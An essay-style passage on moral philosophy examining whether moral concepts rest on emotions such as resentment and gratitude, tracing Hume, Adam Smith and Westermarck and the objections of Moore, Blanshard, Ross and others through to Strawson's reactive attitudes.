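# Whether moral concepts are grounded in emotional reactions such as gratitude and resentment

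## The question and its history from Hume to Westermarck

Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements, or the concepts people use in making them, depend on emotions. Edward Westermarck (1862–1939), a Finnish sociologist and philosopher, developed the version centred on gratitude and resentment. He held that people condemn acts out of a hostile emotion towards whoever causes pain, which he called resentment, and praise acts out of a friendly emotion towards whoever causes pleasure. Gratitude is the most developed form of this friendly emotion. Rationalists hold instead that people recognise by reason that an act is wrong, and that any feelings about it come afterwards.

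An ordinary case illustrates the dispute. A man running for a train knocks down an old woman and keeps running. A passenger who sees this, and knows neither of them, gets angry with him and thinks, "That was wrong." The anger and the thought come at about the same time, and the passenger cannot tell by introspection whether either depends on the other.

### Four things that "grounded in emotion" can mean

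The claim that the passenger's judgement is grounded in anger could mean any of four things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The origin claim is that moral concepts arose historically from emotions. On this view, people have a word like "wrong" because their ancestors grew angry at certain acts and needed a way to express that anger. This could be true even if people now apply the word without anger. For example, a clerk who routinely checks expense claims may mark a false receipt as wrong and feel only boredom.

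The clerk counts against the causal claim, which says that emotions produce people's moral judgements now. But even if he is a rare exception and the claim is broadly true, it does not tell us what moral words mean. The smell of coffee may regularly make someone think that it is morning, but we can explain the word "morning" without mentioning coffee. The philosopher Shaun Nichols takes a position close to this in *Sentimentalism naturalized*. He accepts that emotional responses play a key role in everyday moral judgement, but he thinks contemporary sentimentalists' accounts of such judgement are far too complex to fit what ordinary people do.

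According to the conceptual claim, nobody can explain what moral words mean without referring to emotions. One can accept this and still deny that emotions decide which acts are wrong. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes views on which sentiments detect moral properties roughly as people feel heat. The feeling picks out the property, and people then have to discover what the property really is. A tiled floor feels colder than the rug beside it even when both are the same temperature. If wrongness is like heat, any account of the word "wrong" has to mention anger, but anger can still be mistaken.

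The standard claim is that emotions, perhaps corrected ones, determine which moral judgements are right. It can be true even when the causal claim is false. Suppose that an act is wrong exactly when a well-informed and unbiased person would resent it. A judge could work out that such a person would resent what the defendant did, and so reach a correct verdict without feeling any anger herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) similarly divides the field into claims about what explains moral judgements, what they consist in, what makes them true and how people know them, and likewise treats these as logically independent. An experiment on people's moods therefore bears on the causal claim but hardly at all on the standard claim.

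### The rationalist alternative

In the platform example, a rationalist would say that the passenger sees that the runner has put a minute of his own time above another person's safety, understands that nobody may do that, and is angry as a result. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that some moral principles are self-evident. He was as certain that nobody should put a smaller good of their own ahead of a larger good for someone else as he was that equals added to equals make equals. Westermarck (1932), in *Ethical Relativity*, doubted that this principle was even clear, because it left open whether fish and insects counted. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians should count the pleasure of every sentient being, but Westermarck could not believe that Sidgwick would have found it self-evident that his own lesser good must give way to an insect's greater good.

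Everyday experience offers the rationalist some support. If the passenger learns that the runner was on his way to pull a child off the track, the anger fades, which suggests that it depended on a judgement. A sentimentalist can accept this. The passenger has learned a plain fact about the man's purpose, and Hume himself insisted that a good deal of reasoning often has to come before the sentiment. The two sides disagree about whether, once all such facts are known, reason alone can take the last step from "he knocked her down to save a minute" to "that was wrong", or whether that step requires a feeling.

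Joshua May (2018) argues that people usually do reach moral judgments by reasoning, though often too fast to notice. He says they rely on general principles about intentions, actions and outcomes, and infer from them that an act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people disapprove of the same sorts of things that make them angry anyway, and that also anger apes, and that a rationalist can only treat this as a coincidence. I think rationalists have an answer that this objection doesn't address.

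Injury matters to any creature that can suffer it, so anger and sound reasoning might well both respond to it. Sentimentalism explains this overlap more simply, but the overlap does not rule out the rationalist account.

### Hume's general point of view

David Hume, whose *Treatise of Human Nature* came out in 1739–40, held that the last step in moral judgment is a matter of feeling. He argued that reason alone cannot move people to act, as morality does, or tell them what is right. Lord Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson had already traced moral approval to an inborn moral sense. Hume wanted to explain it by something simpler, which he called sympathy, meaning the passing of feelings from one person to another rather than concern for others. A generous woman makes the people around her happier. Anyone who thinks about her character shares some of their pleasure, and that pleasure leads to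 approval.

Hume saw two problems with this account as it stands. First, people catch the feelings of family and friends much more readily than those of strangers, yet they can approve of a virtuous stranger or even an enemy. Second, an honest, generous person in prison does nobody any good, so there is no pleasure to catch, yet nobody thinks worse of that person's character.

Hume's solution was that people correct their first reactions. They judge a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest", setting aside their mood and their ties to the person, and they consider how such a character tends to affect the people around it. Hume thought they do this because they have to talk to one another, not to match a standard outside human feeling. Someone who calls a man "vicious" expects listeners to agree, and they will not if the word conveys only that the man is the speaker's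 rival.

The correction makes the theory much more believable, but it makes the causal claim harder to defend. The passenger on the platform would be far angrier if the old woman were a relative, but might admit on reflection that this didn't make the shove any more wrong. The passenger's judgement would then have changed while the anger stayed the same. Hume can say that the judgement follows the feeling one would have from the general point of view. That is a good defence of the standard claim but a weaker defence of the causal claim, because a feeling that nobody has cannot cause a judgement.

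### Adam Smith on merit and demerit

Adam Smith (1723–1790), Hume's friend, kept sympathy but explained it differently. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he attributed it mainly to imagination. A spectator pictures himself in someone else's situation and feels some of what he would feel there. This is why people blush for a man who behaves absurdly but feels no shame himself, an example from Smith that Otto Pipatti cites in *Morality Made Visible* (2019).

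Adam Smith thought that people judge an act in two ways. They judge its propriety by whether the agent's motive suits the situation, and they approve if they would have felt much the same in the agent's place. They judge its merit or demerit by the good or harm the motive aims at. This second judgment also requires the spectator to imagine being in the position of the person acted upon. The emotions that count here are gratitude and resentment, because they most directly prompt people to reward and to punish.

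1. The old woman resents the man who knocked her down.
2. The passenger imagines being in the runner's place and cannot go along with his motive.
3. The passenger also imagines being in the old woman's place, and shares her resentment.
4. Since resentment prompts people to punish, the runner now appears to the passenger to deserve punishment. That is what Smith meant by demerit.

The second step matters because resentment alone does not give an act demerit. A thief may bitterly resent the judge who sentences him, but a spectator who approves of the judge's motive will not share that resentment, so the sentence has no demerit.

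Merit works the same way, with gratitude in place of resentment. If someone helps a neighbour purely for private gain and the neighbour does not know it, a spectator who does will not share the neighbour's gratitude. A spectator can also feel gratitude that the person helped does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by the primatologist Frans de Waal about a French handyman who spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew, work worth more than 600 euros. The neighbour and his wife ate lunch without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggested they take a diving course together for about 150 euros, and when the handyman said he could not afford it, the neighbour went alone. Most people who hear this feel the gratitude on the handyman's behalf that his neighbour did not, and for Smith that is enough for his help to have merit.

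Smith's standard was the resentment of an impartial spectator, because the victim's own may be out of all proportion. He usually meant anyone who sees what happened and has no stake in it, and Pipatti stresses that he wrote just as readily of a "bystander" or a "third person". Such a person is angry on the victim's behalf, but less angry than the victim. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* (2019) quotes a passage in which Smith admires the injured man who wants no greater punishment "than what every indifferent person would rejoice to see executed". Smith explained conscience as people turning this spectator on themselves and looking at their own conduct as a stranger would.

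On Adam Smith's account, an act has demerit when an impartial spectator would share the victim's resentment, and merit when the spectator would share the beneficiary's gratitude. "Would" can be read in two ways, and *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* has support for both. Smith may be describing what uninvolved people do in fact feel, which is a psychological claim that observation could show to be mistaken. Or he may be setting a standard based on what a properly informed and fair-minded person would feel, in which case a whole crowd of real bystanders could fall short of it.

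### Westermarck

Westermarck grew up in a Swedish-speaking academic family in Helsinki, then part of the Russian Empire, and became known in 1891 for *The History of Human Marriage*. He taught at the London School of Economics from the early 1900s until 1930, and for much of that time he also held chairs of philosophy in Finland. He first went to Morocco to gather material for a book on morality, and between 1898 and 1914 he spent a total of six years there, learning the local languages and recording customs and beliefs.

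According to Pipatti, Westermarck's *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08) began with an argument about how kindly one should treat a wrongdoer. The participants could not agree, and Westermarck began to wonder why moral ideas differ so much, why they nevertheless agree so often, and why they exist at all. His answer, which runs to 1,500 pages, opens with a general theory of the moral emotions and then surveys what different societies condemn and praise. In *Ethical Relativity* (1932) he restated the theory without most of the anthropology, which he thought had obscured it for some readers.

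He started from Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, which he followed in lectures of 1889 and 1890. The book derives the moral sense from the social instincts of animals that live in groups. Darwin's explanation of remorse particularly impressed him. Darwin argued that hunger or the wish for revenge passes once a person has satisfied it, while sympathy for companions persists. A person who looks back therefore sees that a fleeting instinct overruled a lasting one, and feels dissatisfied.

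By the mid-1890s Westermarck had moved on to his own theory, that disapproval is simply a pain people feel when someone acts on an intention they would not have had in the same position. In the spring of 1897 he gave that up too, and now said that disapproval contains a desire to punish and approval contains a desire to reward.

Scholars disagree about how much of this came from Smith. The philosopher G. H. von Wright judged that Westermarck had reached his main points without Smith's direct influence. Pipatti disagrees, citing students' notes of Westermarck's 1897 lectures on psychology, in which moral rules rest on an impartial spectator's sympathy with the resentment of the injured. The notes make Pipatti's case the stronger one, although Westermarck's letters suggest that his own studies of revenge also played a part. Westermarck openly acknowledged his debt to Smith, and in *Ethical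 Relativity* he called Smith's book "the most important contribution to moral psychology made by any British thinker".

Westermarck took from Smith the idea that moral disapproval is akin to resentment and moral approval to gratitude, along with the figure of the uninvolved spectator. He merged Smith's separate judgements of propriety and merit into a single kind of approval and disapproval, and he did not believe that people generally imagine changing places with others before they judge. He also thought that Smith had overlooked the condemnation of acts that hurt nobody, which often springs from mere aversion to what is strange or disgusting.

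Westermarck kept natural selection from Darwin. Smith had already noticed that resentment protects the creature that feels it, and had attributed this to nature's design. Westermarck could explain how it came about. He argued that resentment grew out of protective reflexes, and that animals disposed to attack a source of pain were better at removing danger. This is a reasonable account of why people have the emotion, but it does not show that they built the concept of wrongness out of it. To show that, Westermarck also had to explain how an emotion could give moral words their meaning.

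Pipatti observes that the word "origin" in Westermarck's title refers less to the historical beginnings of moral ideas than to the emotional basis they still have. Westermarck was therefore defending the conceptual claim as well as the origin claim. He rejected the standard claim outright, because he thought that no emotion can make a judgement true. His reply to the psychologist William McDougall shows his attitude to the causal claim. McDougall had objected that admiration, fear and disgust can all prompt people to pass moral judgements. Westermarck agreed that many emotions can do that, but he wanted to know which ones had led people to form the concepts of right and wrong in the first place. He maintained that there were only two, moral approval and moral disapproval.

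## How an emotion becomes a moral concept

For Westermarck, moral disapproval is resentment that is disinterested and at least apparently impartial. A person's resentment is disinterested if harm to himself is not the reason he feels it, and impartial if it does not depend on how the people concerned are related to him. Moral approval is the friendly counterpart of moral disapproval. These emotions are not yet concepts. A person can feel indignant without having a word for it, and a clerk can mark a false receipt as wrong while feeling no indignation. Westermarck complained that philosophers who traced morality to emotion had mostly neglected how emotions become concepts, and he devoted a chapter of *Ethical Relativity* to the question.

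### Treating a feeling as a quality

People call a storm fearful because they fear it and a feat admirable because they admire it. Each word started from a reaction, but speakers use it as though it described the storm or the feat. Westermarck thought that moral words arose in the same way, through objectivisation. In his view, people who regularly felt disapproval at thefts mistook their own tendency to feel it for a quality of the act, which they called wrongness.

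It matters that Westermarck spoke of a tendency, because if "wrong" reported a feeling the speaker has at that moment, the bored clerk would be saying something false. Moore (1922), in *The Nature of Moral Philosophy*, rejected Westermarck's theory but agreed that it avoids this mistake. On that theory, a person can judge one act much worse than another without being angry about either, so long as he knows from past experience which would anger him more if he saw both.

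Most everyday judgements need even less than that. Someone hears that a man has taken another person's property, recognises this as theft, and calls it wrong because he learned that label along with the language. The people who first used the label felt the emotion. Westermarck nevertheless thought the emotion remained part of the word's "intrinsic meaning". His test was that people who say an act is wrong, and fully mean it, find that they are apt to feel disapproval of such acts, or at least believe that they are. They need not know that this is what the word means, just as most people use the word "cause" without being able to define it.

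Much depends on the check, because the history of a word does not settle what it means now. Brand Blanshard, in *Subjectivism*, a chapter of his *Reason and Goodness*, described a drunkard who sees that he ought not to go back to the bar, knows that he will go, and feels no indignation at himself. Westermarck could answer that the man would still be indignant at someone else who did the same. That is probably true of most drunkards. If it is not true of this one, Westermarck has to say that the man is only repeating a label. But Westermarck could say that about anyone who makes a moral judgment without a tendency to feel indignation, and then no example could count against the conceptual claim. Stroup (1980), in *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, thinks Westermarck was describing how people form moral concepts, not analysing the logic of moral sentences. On that reading the drunkard is much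 less of a problem, but Westermarck has also shown less about what moral words mean.

If wrongness is a projected feeling, hardly anyone notices, and Blanshard finds three causes for this in Westermarck. People readily treat their own experiences as features of things, as when they call a cloud threatening. Within one community nearly everyone condemns the same acts, so the wrongness of lying seems as public as the squareness of a box. And parents, teachers and churches present moral rules as truths from the start. These causes would explain a belief in objective wrongness even if nothing were objectively wrong, but they don't show that nothing is, since people also agree about the shapes of boxes and learn true arithmetic from their teachers. To show that, Westermarck needed a separate argument, which he drew mainly from moral disagreement.

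### "Ought", "wrong", "right" and "just"

A man who has borrowed money from his neighbour and promised to repay it ought to do so. Many rationalists thought that this idea of "ought" could not be broken down into simpler ideas. The Spectator's *Is Conscience an Emotion?* (1915), a review of lectures by the philosopher and theologian Hastings Rashdall, compares the idea of duty in this respect with the ideas of space and causality.

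Westermarck thought that the meaning of "ought" had several parts. Someone who tells a borrower that he ought to repay expresses a wish to influence him and thinks that he might not do it. Both parts are also present in "you ought to get up early if you want to be healthy", which is not a moral remark. The remark about the debt is moral because failing to repay tends to arouse moral disapproval.

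Westermarck gave two reasons for tracing "ought" to disapproval of breaking a rule rather than approval of following it. The first was that nobody would lay down a rule without having thought of someone breaking it. When people asked the Athenian lawgiver Solon why he had set no penalty for killing one's father, he said he had supposed nobody would do it. The second reason is better. If "ought" came from approval, people should feel warmly towards everyone who pays his debts or refrains from murder, and they do not. The word "ought" by itself implies only that failure would be blamed. People may applaud a borrower who goes hungry to repay on time, but they are praising him for resisting a temptation to which most people would have yielded.

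The other words in this group follow from "ought". The borrower acts wrongly when he does what he ought not to do. People can call both his conduct and his character bad, but only his conduct wrong. Westermarck explained this by saying that "wrong" is modelled on breaking a law, and a moral law tells people how to act, not what character to have.

Repaying borrowed money is right in the strict sense that not repaying it would be wrong. In a looser sense, anything that isn't wrong is right. Westermarck pointed out that one act can be better than another but not "more right", because an act either conforms to the rule or does not. He also took "wrong" to be the basic idea, whereas people usually think of it as a departure from "right". On his account, people first disapproved of those who kept what they had borrowed, then made a rule against it, and then needed a word for keeping the rule.

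Blanshard objected that this leaves "right" with no meaning of its own. Someone who says that Chamberlain was right at Munich need not think that every other course would have been wrong. Westermarck's looser sense covers that example, since more than one course may be free of wrong. Explaining a word through its opposite does not make it meaningless either. "Safe" is a useful word even though it means roughly "free from danger".

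The neighbour also has a right to her money, which means the borrower owes the duty to her in particular. Westermarck used the example of a slave to show why this matters. If people condemn killing the slave only because the master loses property, they recognise a duty to the master but not that the slave has a right to life.

An unjust act violates someone's right, and the word "unjust" emphasises its partiality. If a borrower owes the same sum to a friend and a stranger and repays only the friend, he wrongs the stranger, and calling this unjust draws attention to the favouritism. People seldom call a murder unjust, because it is so glaringly wrong that they do not think about partiality, but they readily use the word for a judge who convicts an innocent man to save a guilty one. Justice also requires equal punishments for equal offences, since a person punished more heavily than others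 can complain that the court favoured the others. "Just" is sometimes a word of praise, because it is hard to be impartial when one's own interests are at stake. But calling something "only just" does not praise it, so Westermarck traced this concept too to disapproval.

Blanshard had a better objection here. To see that a payment is unjust, a person has to work out who owes what to whom and which differences between the people matter, and no feeling can do that. Impartiality, he argued, means applying a principle, which takes intelligence. Westermarck agreed that emotions depend on beliefs. His example was a lie that makes us indignant until we learn that it saved the life of the person who was told it. He could therefore say that we use thought to detect partiality and that our condemnation of it comes from emotion. That is a reasonable position, but it means that disapproval supplies only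 part of the concept of justice.

### "Good", "virtue" and "merit"

If the neighbour had been short of money herself when she made the loan, and had asked for nothing in return, people would say that this was good of her. Beds and meals can be good too, but Westermarck thought that the word in its moral sense expresses a tendency to feel moral approval, which includes a kindly feeling towards a person seen as a cause of pleasure.

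Westermarck's evidence came from how people talk. They say that a father who supports his children does right, but not that it is good of him. They don't call a man good for not robbing his neighbour. Any act that falls under moral judgement is either right or wrong, but many acts are neither good nor bad. People also accept a man saying "I have done my duty", but find "I am a good man" obnoxious. Westermarck thought this was because "good" is praise, and people dislike those who praise themselves.

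Westermarck held that the concepts of duty and goodness grew from different emotions. If he is right, some philosophers were wrong to define duty as whatever produces the most good, and others were wrong to define the good as whatever one ought to do. The examples support him fairly well, at least for English. He said the main terms had equivalents in other European languages, but did not claim to know how far this was true elsewhere.

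A virtue is a lasting disposition that people tend to approve of. A man who has no taste for alcohol has the virtue of sobriety just as much as one who has overcome a craving, although the second may deserve more credit. But the virtue must have been tested, because nobody would praise people for sobriety if they had never come across alcohol.

Merit combines the two emotions. To call the neighbour's loan meritorious is to say that it was good and that others ought to recognise it as good. The first part comes from approval, and the second from the disapproval that people would feel if it went unrecognised. Westermarck therefore thought it would be blasphemous to call the acts of an infinitely good God meritorious, because that would suggest their goodness might be overlooked. Because he separates "good" from "ought", he can also allow for acts that are good to do but not wrong to omit.

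### When a moral judgement is true

Westermarck gave the sentence "this is good" two readings. On the first, the speaker claims that the act is good regardless of how anyone feels about it. Westermarck thought no act is good in this way, so on this reading the sentence is always false. On the second, "good" expresses the speaker's tendency to approve, and the sentence is true if the speaker has that tendency towards the act and false if not.

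He compared this with "the sun sets". When everyone believed that the sun moved and the earth stood still, the sentence was always false. People who know better still use it, and now it is true in the evening and false at noon. Stroup therefore separates the plain man, who believes in objective wrongness and means to assert it, from the theorist, who has given up that belief but still uses the old words for his own moral feelings.

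If "murder is wrong" is false on the first reading, "murder is not wrong" would seem to be true. This denies that murder is objectively wrong without saying that it is objectively permitted, though it may sound like permission. Similarly, someone who does not believe in witches can truly say of any woman that she is not a witch, without vouching for her behaviour. A person who denies that murder is objectively wrong may still condemn it in the second sense.

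Blanshard thought the second reading made people almost infallible about morality, since they know their own feelings better than anyone else. This goes too far, because the sentence depends on a tendency, and people can be wrong about their tendencies. A manager may sincerely think she would be indignant at anyone who cheated on expenses, then discover that she feels no indignation when a likeable colleague does it. Westermarck also pointed out that people often hypocritically condemn things they have no tendency to disapprove of.

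John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated Abraham Lincoln, is a harder case. Blanshard said that if Booth sincerely approved of his act, then on Westermarck's theory he was not mistaken about it. That is correct on the second reading. Other people can truly say, in that sense, that the act was wicked, but they cannot say that Booth was wrong about its moral quality. On the first reading Booth was mistaken, but so is everyone who calls the act objectively wicked. Anyone who thinks Booth was mistaken and his critics were not must reject Westermarck's account of moral truth.

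### Whether two people can disagree

Moore thought the theory made moral disagreement impossible. Suppose one person says an act is wrong and another says it is not. If the first means only that such acts tend to make him indignant, and the second means only that they do not tend to make her indignant, both can be right. They no more contradict each other than if he said "I came from Cambridge today" and she said "I did not". Yet people certainly seem to disagree about morality, and Moore found it hard to believe they could be so badly mistaken about whether they disagree.

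He added that the problem would remain if "wrong" referred to the feelings of an impartial spectator in the speaker's society, because two people from different societies would still be talking about different spectators. If the word referred to the feelings of all mankind, they would contradict each other, but people often call an act wrong while knowing that some people do not object to it.

Westermarck replied by comparing moral disagreement to disagreement about food. If one person says that a food is disagreeable and another says that it isn't, everybody would say that they have different opinions about it, although each, if challenged, would probably admit to expressing only a feeling. The word "opinion" covers both feelings and beliefs, so in his view two people can also differ in opinion about an act by feeling differently about it.

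This answers Moore's objection as he worded it, but not much more. It shows that people use "a difference of opinion" loosely. Moore's point was that one person denies what the other asserts, and the diners stop doing that as soon as they admit that they were talking about their own tastes. A diner can end the argument by saying "I suppose I just don't like olives", but people who argue about whether torture is wrong do not usually accept "I suppose I just don't like torture" as a restatement of their view.

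Westermarck's own theory offered a better reply. In that theory, ordinary speakers claim that an act has or lacks an objective quality. When two of them disagree, they contradict each other, and their only mistake is believing that the quality exists. Stroup uses the distinction between ordinary speakers and theorists to answer another of Moore's objections. It works here too, because Moore's evidence is that people seem to disagree, and he mostly had ordinary speakers in mind.

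That leaves two people who both accept Westermarck's theory and speak in the second sense. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson explained how they can still disagree, first in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He distinguished disagreement in belief from what he later called disagreement in attitude. Two people planning to dine together may agree about every fact and still disagree, because one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. They cannot both have what they want, and each may try to persuade the other.

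Stevenson's distinction fits Westermarck's view well, because Westermarck thought disapproval contains a desire to punish and "ought" expresses a wish to influence what people do. If one person wants the borrower shamed into paying and another wants him left alone, they are opposed even though both describe their own feelings correctly. Moore replied to Stevenson in 1942 that he was inclined both to accept Stevenson's view and to keep his own earlier one, and that he did not know which inclination was stronger.

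Disagreement in attitude does not explain everything Moore noticed. Two bidders who want the same chair at an auction don't think each other mistaken, but people who quarrel over a moral question usually do. Westermarck can attribute this to their belief in objective values, but he has to accept that people who gave up that belief would no longer have quite the same kind of quarrel.

### Ross, Sorley and Rashdall

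The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross agreed with Moore and added an objection about time. If someone comes to admire an act of self-denial that nobody noticed for years, he will say that it was good all along, not that it became good when he began to admire it. Westermarck replied that his theory allowed for this, because goodness depends on a tendency to approve rather than on anyone's actual approval. A person can judge that an unnoticed act was of the kind he approves of. Westermarck also used Ross's account of beauty against him. Ross held that an object can be both beautiful and ugly if it gives one person aesthetic enjoyment and repels another. These two people plainly differ in opinion about it, so Ross could not consistently consider Moore's argument against Westermarck unanswerable.

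Blanshard gave a harder version of Ross's case. When people say that the burning of witches in the fifteenth century was horrible, he argued, they mean something that would be true even if they had never lived, so its truth does not seem to depend on their tendencies. Westermarck's definition allows an answer, because it refers to the tendency of the person making the judgement. Someone alive now can think about a world in which the burnings took place but he was never born, and he will disapprove of them there too. He can therefore say truly that the burnings would have been wrong even if he had never lived.

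The same answer helps with Blanshard's imagined tenant. If the tenant's duty to pay the rent depends on his disapproval of not paying, he could get rid of the duty by training himself out of the feeling. Westermarck doubted that people could do this at will, since their moral reactions belong to a mental constitution "which we cannot change as we please" (quoted in Stroup). A tenant who now disapproves of cheating landlords will also disapprove of the plan to stop minding it. But if he carried the plan out, he could then truly say, in Westermarck's second sense, that he had no duty to pay. Blanshard thought this showed the theory to be false. Westermarck would have replied that other people still disapproved, and that there had never been anything more to the duty than such disapproval.

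W. R. Sorley, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought that Westermarck had confused where moral judgements come from with what they are about. People have sensations before they have knowledge of objects, but it does not follow that a judgement about a table is about sensations. Likewise, feelings may come before moral judgements, but once people make such judgements the question is whether they are valid. Westermarck answered that Sorley had not explained how people got from the emotion to the judgement, whereas objectivisation did. He also said that a concept based on an emotion could not give a judgement objective validity. He needed more than the history of the concept to support this disputed claim, just as explaining how people come to believe in tables would not be enough to prove that tables don't exist.

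Sorley's other objection was that without objective validity "this is good" could be neither true nor false, and would be only an emotion mistakenly put into the form of a proposition. Westermarck's two readings deal with this, since the sentence is false on one reading and either true or false on the other. Westermarck added that if it is a mistake to put emotions into this form, everyone who calls something wonderful or hateful makes it.

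The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) places Moore's belief in irreducible moral facts close to the views of Rashdall and Sidgwick. Rashdall and Moore both objected to Westermarck's theory by asking how he could call anything morally higher than anything else. Moore gave the example of someone who believes in doing good to his enemies and someone who believes in doing good only to his friends. If Westermarck calls the first belief higher, Moore argued, he can mean only that he shares it, and people clearly mean more than that. Westermarck agreed that he could mean only that and that most people meant more, but he did not think that meaning it made it true.

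Rashdall accused Westermarck of ranking some emotions above others, and of appealing to "the voice of reason" after denying that reason had any bearing on conduct. Stroup examined Westermarck's own copy of Rashdall's book and found his replies in it. Westermarck had written "not morally higher" next to the first charge, with a reminder that people also speak of higher animals, and "Shameless!" with a row of exclamation marks next to the second. He had good reason to be annoyed, because the chapter Rashdall was attacking describes the influence of reasoning on moral judgements as immense.

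Rashdall also feared that the theory would be fatal to people's deepest spiritual convictions. Westermarck answered, correctly, that a theory may be dangerous and still be true. But Westermarck did think that some moral views were better informed than others, and Blanshard took this as a sign that he believed in objective values after all. However, a judgement can rest on better knowledge of an act's consequences without describing an objective moral quality. This leaves open whether a moral emotion can also fit or fail to fit its object, apart from any mistake about the facts.

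### Emotivism, error theory and "if" clauses

Westermarck's view resembles that of later emotivists such as A. J. Ayer, writing in 1936, who held that a person who says "stealing is wrong" asserts nothing and only expresses a feeling, as if he had said "stealing!" in a tone of horror. Blanshard places Westermarck midway between the emotivists and Hume. As he reads Hume, the speaker asserts that people in general have a certain feeling about the act, while for Westermarck the speaker asserts something about his own feelings. Westermarck allowed that people sometimes use moral words merely to vent an emotion, but he thought that every proposition was either true or false, and he counted "this is good" as a proposition.

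J. L. Mackie's error theory is closer to Westermarck's first reading. In *Ethics* (1977), Mackie argued that people who make ordinary moral judgements are claiming that there are objective values, which would determine what people should do whatever they wanted. He thought that no such values exist and that these claims are therefore all false. Like Westermarck, he thought that people project their attitudes onto the things that arouse them. Stroup also treats Westermarck as an error theorist. The main difference is that Westermarck's second reading gives moral sentences a revised meaning on which many of them are true.

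A problem about logic shows why the differences matter. Peter Geach raised it in the 1960s, using a point from the logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem. Consider this argument about the borrower:

1. If it is wrong not to repay the loan, it is wrong to help him avoid repaying it.
2. It is wrong not to repay the loan.
3. Therefore it is wrong to help him avoid repaying it.

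The argument is plainly valid. But someone can accept the first step without disapproving of anything, because it is only about what follows if not repaying is wrong. If "wrong" only expresses disapproval, it is hard to see what the word means in that "if" clause, or how it can mean the same there as in the second step. If its meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow. This is a serious problem for emotivists. Later philosophers in the same tradition, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have tried to solve it by working out a logic for attitudes.

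Mackie avoids this problem because, on his view, "wrong" stands for the same supposed quality throughout the argument. He can say that the argument is valid but its second step is false. The same holds for Westermarck's first reading. His second reading also keeps the argument valid, because each step then asserts something about the speaker's tendencies. He can also borrow Stevenson's account of disagreement without facing the problem, because he can agree that people's attitudes clash without agreeing that moral sentences only express attitudes.

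Westermarck faces a different difficulty with the first step, which on the second reading becomes "if I tend to disapprove of his not repaying, I tend to disapprove of helping him avoid it". That is a claim about the speaker's psychology, and it may well be false. A man might be quick to condemn people who don't pay their debts and be untroubled by the friends who help them, yet still accept that if not paying is wrong, so is helping. He might use the argument to criticise his own lack of feeling about the friends. Westermarck could say that the man would disapprove of the friends if he thought about it calmly and impartially. But then the truth of the judgement depends on how the man would feel under better conditions, not just on the tendencies he has.

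## Whether the emotion must be justified by the act

Resentment can be a poor guide to whether an act is wrong. A man who returns to his car an hour late and finds a parking ticket may resent the warden who wrote it, although the warden did nothing wrong. An employer who deducts the price of a broken vase from his cleaner's wages, knowing that his own son broke it, does wrong. But the cleaner may not resent it if she grew up among people who expected employers to do such things.

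Westermarck could explain part of this. Moral disapproval is impartial, and the man would not mind if the warden ticketed a stranger. Most people who heard about the wages would be indignant on the cleaner's behalf. But sometimes nearly everyone in a community lacks the feeling. If the householders of a town have no tendency to disapprove of cheating their servants, each of them can truly say, in Westermarck's second sense, that it is not wrong. An outsider who disapproves can truly say that it is wrong, but cannot say that the householders' feelings are mistaken.

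Westermarck allowed only two ways of criticising an emotion. A person may feel it "by mistake", because of a false belief, as when he is indignant with one person for what another did. Other people may also call it "unjustified", meaning that they would not feel it in his place or cannot share it. The philosopher Franz Brentano had argued that emotions can be right or wrong much as beliefs can be true or false, but Westermarck dismissed this as another futile attempt to make moral judgements objective.

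Many later philosophers went back to something like Brentano's idea. They hold that an act is wrong when resentment of it is fitting, whether or not anybody resents it. A fitting emotion represents its object correctly. Fear fits a bridge with rotten planks even if nobody crossing it is afraid, but not a sound bridge that sways. The philosopher Justin D'Arms traces this family of theories from Brentano in 1889 and A. C. Ewing in 1948 to John McDowell, David Wiggins and Allan Gibbard in the 1980s and 1990s.

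Resentment can be fitting even if people would not feel it if they were calmer or knew more. A calm and well-informed person may also be callous, so his failure to resent an act would not show that the act was innocent. On the new theory, he fails to see that resentment is fitting.

### Resentment as a response to ill will

Whether resentment fits an act depends on what resentment is a response to. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) compares two ways in which someone might tread on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person does it accidentally while trying to help as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt arouses strong resentment. Similarly, people are grateful to someone who meant to help them, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit them.

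Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes. They are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show one another, and they rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill, which varies with the relationship. A woman may resent her husband for forgetting her birthday, but she would hardly resent her dentist for it. A deliberate snub can hurt someone even if it does them no other harm, because people care about goodwill for its own sake.

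Westermarck's definition of resentment mentions only a living being and the pain it causes, but he recognised that resentment also responds to people's attitudes. He quoted Seneca's remark that most of what enrages people is insult rather than injury. He also thought that when people stop to think, their resentment distinguishes accidents from intended injuries, takes account of motives, and weakens towards animals, small children and the insane once they realise that these cannot judge what they are doing. Westermarck treated these as facts about how resentment behaves, whereas Strawson made the concern with other people's attitudes central to resentment, which makes it easier to say when the feeling is out of place.

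The reactive attitudes also have impersonal and self-directed forms. The old woman on the station platform resents the man who knocked her down. The passenger who saw it is indignant, which Strawson described as resentment on behalf of another. The old woman can also be indignant on her own behalf, provided she could feel the same for someone else. If the man later feels guilty, he is demanding of himself what they demanded of him.

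Strawson thought that people who feel any one of resentment, guilt and indignation normally feel the others too. He imagined someone who resents every slight to himself and feels guilty about his slights to others, but is never indignant when one stranger mistreats another. Such a person would believe that only he had a claim on everyone's regard, and that only he owed such regard to everyone. Strawson doubted that this was more than a conceptual possibility.

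### Excuses and exemptions

The old woman might resent the runner less if she learned that someone had pushed him into her, that he hadn't seen her, or that he had no other way to reach a child on the track. These excuses show that he injured her without ill will or disregard, but he is still a normal adult whom she could resent for something else.

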